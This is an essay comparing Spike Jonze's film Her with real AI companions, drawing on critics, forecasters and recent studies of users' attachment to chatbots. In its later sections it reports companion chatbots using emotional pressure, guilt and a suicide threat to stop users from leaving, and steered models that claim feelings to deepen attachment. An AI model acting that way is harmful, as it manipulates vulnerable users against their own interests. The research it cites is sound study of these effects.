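The journalist Karen Hao, who has reported on OpenAI, describes Altman as "deeply obsessed" with *Her* and says he has invoked it throughout the company's history as what OpenAI should be building. She explains that artificial general intelligence, the company's stated goal, has no agreed definition, so OpenAI's leaders borrow from popular culture to describe it. Film Stories' *What OpenAI CEO Sam Altman gets wrong about his favourite film* quotes her and accuses Altman of treating a melancholy film about human connection as a "pitch deck". It argues that he overlooks the crowds who mutter into their earpieces and never look at each other, and the final shot, in which Theodore has only Amy for company.

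Artnet News' *Big Tech Is Using Art as a Dystopian Honeypot* places Altman among entrepreneurs who see dystopian science fiction as pitch material and miss the criticism. But it concedes that *Her* isn't really dystopian, which weakens the charge. Jonze deliberately made Theodore's city pleasant and treats the couple with sympathy. TechnoLlama complains about the opposite misreading, by people who take a love story for an anti-AI film. A viewer who comes away thinking that Samantha would be nice to have has missed something, but hasn't reversed the film's meaning.

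Technologists have often borrowed one part of a story and left the rest. The Conversation describes a "sci-fi feedback loop", in which technology inspires fiction that then inspires more technology. An early chatbot gave Jonze the idea for *Her*, which later influenced GPT-4o. Employees of the virtual-reality company Oculus received copies of the novel *Ready Player One* while they developed its headsets. The designer of the Palm Pilot's operating system said that the starship bridge in *Star Trek* had influenced his interface, and presumably this was not taken as a misreading of the series. Altman similarly singled out the conversational interface in *Her* for praise, and the film's prediction that people would talk to a personal agent in ordinary language has largely come true.

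Before the voice auditions, Jang also worked with a film director on how ChatGPT should behave, including how it should answer a user who asked, "Will you be my girlfriend?" According to the Post's report in The Spokesman-Review, their scripted answer offered the user "a cheerleader not a participant" in romantic matters. This counts against Film Stories' claim that Altman sees *Her* as an advertisement for an "erotic partner" who saves people from dealing with one another. At the least, the OpenAI staff who designed ChatGPT's manner in 2023 didn't want it to be a romantic partner like Samantha.

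However, a scripted refusal only deals with people who ask. One of OpenAI's promotional videos showed GPT-4o encouraging a man before a job interview, much as a girlfriend might, according to The Conversation. Theodore falls in love through the warm, attentive voice that is part of the interface Altman admired, so Altman can't easily copy that interface without risking that users will fall in love too. This is a better criticism than saying he failed to watch the ending, and it doesn't depend on the casting records.

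Altman's critics also credit the film with a warning it barely gives. Artnet News observes that nothing in *Her* prepares viewers for companies that use chatbots to exploit people's psychological weaknesses. The firm that sells Samantha never tries to keep Theodore using her, and he loses her because she outgrows him.

### An obliging woman

Lynn Hershman Leeson, an artist known for feminist work on interactive technology, says that her film *Teknolust* (2002), with Tilda Swinton, directly inspired Jonze's *Her* and that he didn't credit her. She also argues, as Artnet News reports, that he left Samantha "subservient and as a kind of slave" to Theodore's wishes. The fantasy of a woman made to order goes back at least to the Greek myth of Pygmalion, a sculptor whose statue came to life for him.

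The first half of the film fits her description well. Theodore buys Samantha, and she is funny, curious about him and available at any hour. But she quarrels with him and eventually leaves, so any fantasy of ownership does not last. Theodore sounds foolish when he tries to claim her as his, and Jonze seems to intend this.

A feminist critic could answer that Samantha's independence still serves Theodore's education, since he learns to write an honest letter after she leaves. TechnoLlama comes close to granting this while praising the film. He calls it a man's journey of self-discovery and says that an imaginary friend could have filled Samantha's role just as well. That can't be quite right, because Samantha breaks Theodore's heart by loving 641 others, which an imaginary friend wouldn't have done. But the audience does see Samantha almost entirely through him, and the film doesn't show the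 life she wants for herself once she has it.

The demonstration of GPT-4o is much easier to criticise, and the criticism holds regardless of whose voice Sky was. OpenAI had five voices and chose to present Sky, which struck many viewers as flirtatious. Ars Technica, as quoted in The Conversation, found the AI willing "to laugh at your jokes and your dumb hat". Samantha also laughs at Theodore's jokes, but she can get bored with him, whereas Sky's good humour was built into the product. Even the line OpenAI wrote for turning down a suitor offers him a cheerleader.

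## How closely do real AI companions resemble Samantha?

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for his predictions about AI, reviewed *Her* as a forecast around the time it came out, and mostly liked it. *Our personal AI companions of the future* dates Samantha to 2029, when he thought human-level AI would be believable. He expected that by then it would be easy to give her a virtual body, using lenses that project her image onto Theodore's retinas and devices that simulate touch. He thought she improves too fast, because she outgrows humanity in about a year and he expected AI capability only to double in that time. He also saw no reason for the OSes to leave, since by the end Samantha could have kept Theodore company with a trivial part of her mind.

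The economist Robin Hanson found the film engaging but hopeless as a forecast. *Her Isn't Realistic*, a post on Overcoming Bias, compares it to a version of *Titanic* in which the iceberg makes a hole in the ship and the passengers just walk around the hole. Theodore pays a small sum for a mind more powerful than most people's and uses it mainly to chat. He doesn't have it do his job, and his friends keep theirs. A few months later, all the OSes leave and refuse to provide copies. Hanson likened this to a world where children can buy nuclear weapons for a dollar, a few use them to blast out a fun cave to explore, and then somebody mislays all the weapons.

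In late 2026, Kurzweil's date looks reasonable, or even a little cautious. AI models can talk fluently, sort email and edit a manuscript, as Samantha does early in the film, and they outdo most people at mathematics and programming. Nobody knows whether any of them feels anything. Virtual bodies have made less difference than Kurzweil expected. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) notes that the companion app Replika lets users project their companion into the room with augmented reality. But one Replika user interviewed for the paper still ended her relationship with her companion, because she wanted to spend time with somebody physically. She also said it could discuss a film with her only by searching the web for things to say.

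Hanson's complaint about jobs has also aged well. Theodore's letter-writing may be the easiest job in the film to hand over to a language model. Hanson also found it absurd that anyone would use such a powerful machine mainly for conversation, but many people do turn to AI for company. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a third of 2,028 British adults surveyed had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most of these people used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, so the same software is often used for both work and company. Hanson did allow that the film might accurately describe how someone would respond to a particular sort of AI, and that response was what interested Jonze.

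### One Samantha, many instances

Samantha's confession that she is talking to thousands of other people, and loves hundreds of them, seems to anticipate how companies now run a single model for huge numbers of users at once. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, agrees that she resembles a language model but points out that, crucially, she knows how many conversations she is having and could presumably discuss them. A chatbot can't, because each conversation runs as a separate instance with no access to the others.

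An instance combines the model, which is the same for everybody, with the text of one conversation. The model works out each reply from that text, which contains nothing about what other users are typing. If Theodore asked a chatbot how many other people it was talking to, it could say there were probably a great many, but it couldn't count them or say how many it loved.

A chatbot's "I" can therefore refer to different things. In one of Shanahan's examples, a chatbot says that talking to the user will help it improve. Any improvement would come from later training, so "I" has to refer to something beyond the conversation. In another example, a user accuses the chatbot of having said something in a different window. The chatbot can reasonably deny this, because "I" here refers only to the present conversation.

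Shanahan was describing chatbots of early 2024 and left out any that remember earlier conversations. Memory makes the difference smaller, since a companion can now bring up what the same person said last month, but it still can't tell that person about its other users.

This changes the scene that upsets Theodore most. Jollimore's worry about divided attention doesn't apply to instances, because each responds only to its own conversation. A real Theodore would, in a sense, have his companion to himself, though the same model might be generating similar replies for thousands of strangers.

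### Autonomy and manipulation

Jonze doesn't think today's chatbots are much like Samantha. Gizmodo's *Spike Jonze, Filmmaker Behind 'Her,' Warns of 'Manipulative' AI Chatbot Design* reported his remarks at a June 2026 conference held by the software company Replit. He finds it awkward when people compliment him on Samantha's "incredible user interface". He wanted the audience to feel that she had autonomy, which he thinks current technology lacks, so he sees the likeness as only "on the surface". He called AIs that pretend to be human "manipulative", and said children need to learn that these very seductive systems are still only recognising patterns.

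*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) supports the point about autonomy. It describes the same 16 interviews, with people who had an AI partner when they were between 18 and 25. One man told his companion what he wanted and didn't really ask how she felt. A woman declared her love to a companion that kept gently telling her to love somebody in the real world. She persisted, and after three or four days it agreed to be with her. Samantha, by contrast, can refuse Theodore and mean it. Another participant noticed that he now wanted a human partner who was "a little more obedient", which is very close to what Catherine accused Theodore of wanting.

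Most people in these relationships know they are talking to software, so a companion's human manner alone doesn't deceive them about what it is. One of the men interviewed hated it when his companion reminded him. Jonze's charge of manipulation fits better when a user tries to leave. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional pressure at that moment. One chatbot said, "I exist solely for you, remember?" Such tactics kept people talking for longer. In Chen and Hiniker's study, a companion threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. The audit covered specialised companion apps, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT behaves this way.

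### Who ends it

Samantha decides to leave and says goodbye, but with a real companion, the company usually decides when the service ends. In *Five Things the Movie Her Got Wrong, and a Bit Right*, Khoo (2024) observed that nobody in the film pays a subscription, so nobody worries that a company will take the service away. He also predicted that personal AIs would never disappear, partly because companies earn monthly fees from them. OpenAI has since twice withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT, the model it first demonstrated with Sky's voice.

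OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o from most users on 6–7 August 2025, when GPT-5 became the default model. Protests began within hours. OpenAI then restored access for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). This happened within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI withdrew the model again on 13 February 2026, and this withdrawal seems to have been permanent.

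In its announcement of 29 January 2026, OpenAI said that newer models had improved personalities and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This figure understates how many people wanted the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, outside developers could keep using it, so the company could still run it. Kurzweil assumed that an AI that could easily stay would stay, but OpenAI preferred to concentrate on the models most people used.

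Some users were grief-stricken. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language #keep4o posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, while 13% described relying on it for work. One student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Many objected mainly to having no choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who join a protest are likely to be more attached than most users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts by theme. Roughly 15% concerned people's experiences with GPT-4o, and about as many concerned OpenAI's response and whether users could trust it.

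Most ChatGPT users don't seem to regard it as a Samantha. De Freitas and his colleagues compared the arrival of GPT-5 with Replika's removal of erotic role-play. Both changes upset users on Reddit, but Replika's users wrote more about loss. In surveys, Replika users said they felt closer to their companion than to anybody except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked it below every human relationship.

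A company can also change a companion without withdrawing it. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's interviews had a partner that ran on Anthropic's Claude and had promised to love her forever. After a safety update, it began refusing intimate conversation. When she protested that it had changed, it answered that it couldn't promise to stay the same because the company could alter its parameters at any time. This may have been a guess, since a model can't observe its own training. Another woman wondered after each update whether her partner was still himself or a new model that had inherited his memories. Theodore might have asked the same about Samantha after her upgrade, but she and the other OSes wrote it themselves.

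Most participants blamed the company for such changes and forgave the companion. The study relied on 16 people's accounts of their own lives, so it shows that safety updates can cause real distress, but not how often they do or whether they prevented worse harm. One participant wanted more help limiting her use, because she had to shut her phone in a drawer to study.

Seven of the 16 broke up with their companions, though five later went back. One woman, who had started her relationship after a breakup with a human boyfriend, deleted the app about two months later because she was enjoying time with her friends again. No one in *Her* outgrows an AI in this way.

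### Does a voice make people more attached?

In its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, OpenAI warned that the model's human-like voice might encourage emotional reliance, meaning dependence on an AI for comfort or company so heavily that it may harm the user or their other relationships. Early testers had said things to the model that suggested they were forming a bond with it. Later studies give the warning only limited support, though it seemed plausible to viewers who had watched Theodore fall in love with a voice.

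People with AI partners can care a lot about voice. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) studied a Reddit community of that name with more than 27,000 members. They used an AI model to classify 1,506 of its top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025. About a sixth of the posts were about coping with model updates and loss, and 9% of the discussions in that group were about voice changes. One member complained that after such a change, her companion seemed to have no idea what their relationship was.

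More posts described a relationship that began unintentionally, as Theodore's did (10.2%), than one the person had sought out (6.5%). The unintentional ones most often began while the person was using AI for practical tasks. ChatGPT was the partner in 36.7% of posts and Replika in 1.6%, although Replika users have their own forum. A quarter of posts reported a clear net benefit and 3% a net harm, while 9.5% acknowledged emotional dependence. These numbers are weak evidence about whether AI partners are good for people, because they describe popular posts in a group that exists to support such relationships, and people who had bad experiences may have left or never joined. A second AI model also agreed only moderately with the first one's classifications.

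To test the effects of voice, researchers from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to type to GPT-4o, talk to it with a neutral voice, or talk to it with an engaging voice that was more expressive and emotionally responsive (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They asked participants to use it for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and varied whether people discussed personal subjects, impersonal ones or anything they liked. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the researchers registered their question about the engaging voice before the trial began, so they didn't choose it after seeing the results.

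Both voices led to slightly less emotional dependence than typing when the time people spent was held constant. On a scale from 1 to 5, the difference was about 0.07 for the neutral voice and 0.11 for the engaging one. People who typed also revealed more about themselves. Fang and colleagues suggest that typing is more private, and that people who read a chatbot's words can imagine whatever voice they find most comfortable.

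Voice might still have increased dependence by leading people to use the chatbot for longer. People with the engaging voice used it for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for typists, and those who used it for longer were more dependent. Holding time constant leaves out this difference in use, even though the voice probably caused it. The benefits of voice also faded with heavy use, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less with other people than heavy typists did. But participants chose how long to use the chatbot, so heavy use and dependence might be linked because dependent people used it more. Since everybody used a chatbot, the trial also can't show whether any version was better than no chatbot.

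The choice of voice that Theodore is offered may matter. In an exploratory analysis, participants randomly assigned a chatbot voice of the opposite gender ended up lonelier and more dependent, but the researchers examined so many traits that this could be due to chance.

These people also weren't much like Theodore. Most had never used a companion app, and they averaged about five minutes a day. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a four-week trial of the same design. When participants in that trial could talk about anything, only 9.6% of conversations were for emotional support.

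A chatbot's manner may matter more than whether it speaks aloud. The strongest evidence comes from Kirk and colleagues, who had 2,028 participants talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that acted eager for a relationship. The versions at the eager end joked, claimed to have feelings and shared what they presented as secrets. Each participant got one version at random, so differences between the groups can be attributed to the AI's behaviour.

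The relationship-seeking versions made people sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and raised their desire for future AI companionship by about as much. People found these versions 11 points more engaging at first, but only 4 points more by the end of the month. People who used them had no better emotional and social health than people who used the colder versions. For every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, about one additional person came to want the AI more while liking it less. Attachment was greatest with a moderately warm version, and typical models released in 2025 were already close to that level of warmth. The trial did not compare voice with text.

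Four weeks is too short to show how a long relationship turns out. Studies of loneliness have had conflicting results. *CoMPASS* (2026) cites several that found companion users were lonelier on average, and others that found chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. Both findings could be right, since lonely people may seek out companions and feel better for a while. In De Freitas's experiments, the relief recurred over a week of daily use but didn't build up.

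The relationship-seeking versions in Kirk and colleagues' trial also made people more inclined to believe that AI is conscious, by about 5 points out of 100. All the versions used the same model and differed only in how they behaved. Theodore tells Samantha that she feels real to him, and Jonze wrote her so that he would be right. A user who feels the same about a chatbot has much weaker grounds, because a company can produce that feeling by making the chatbot friendlier.
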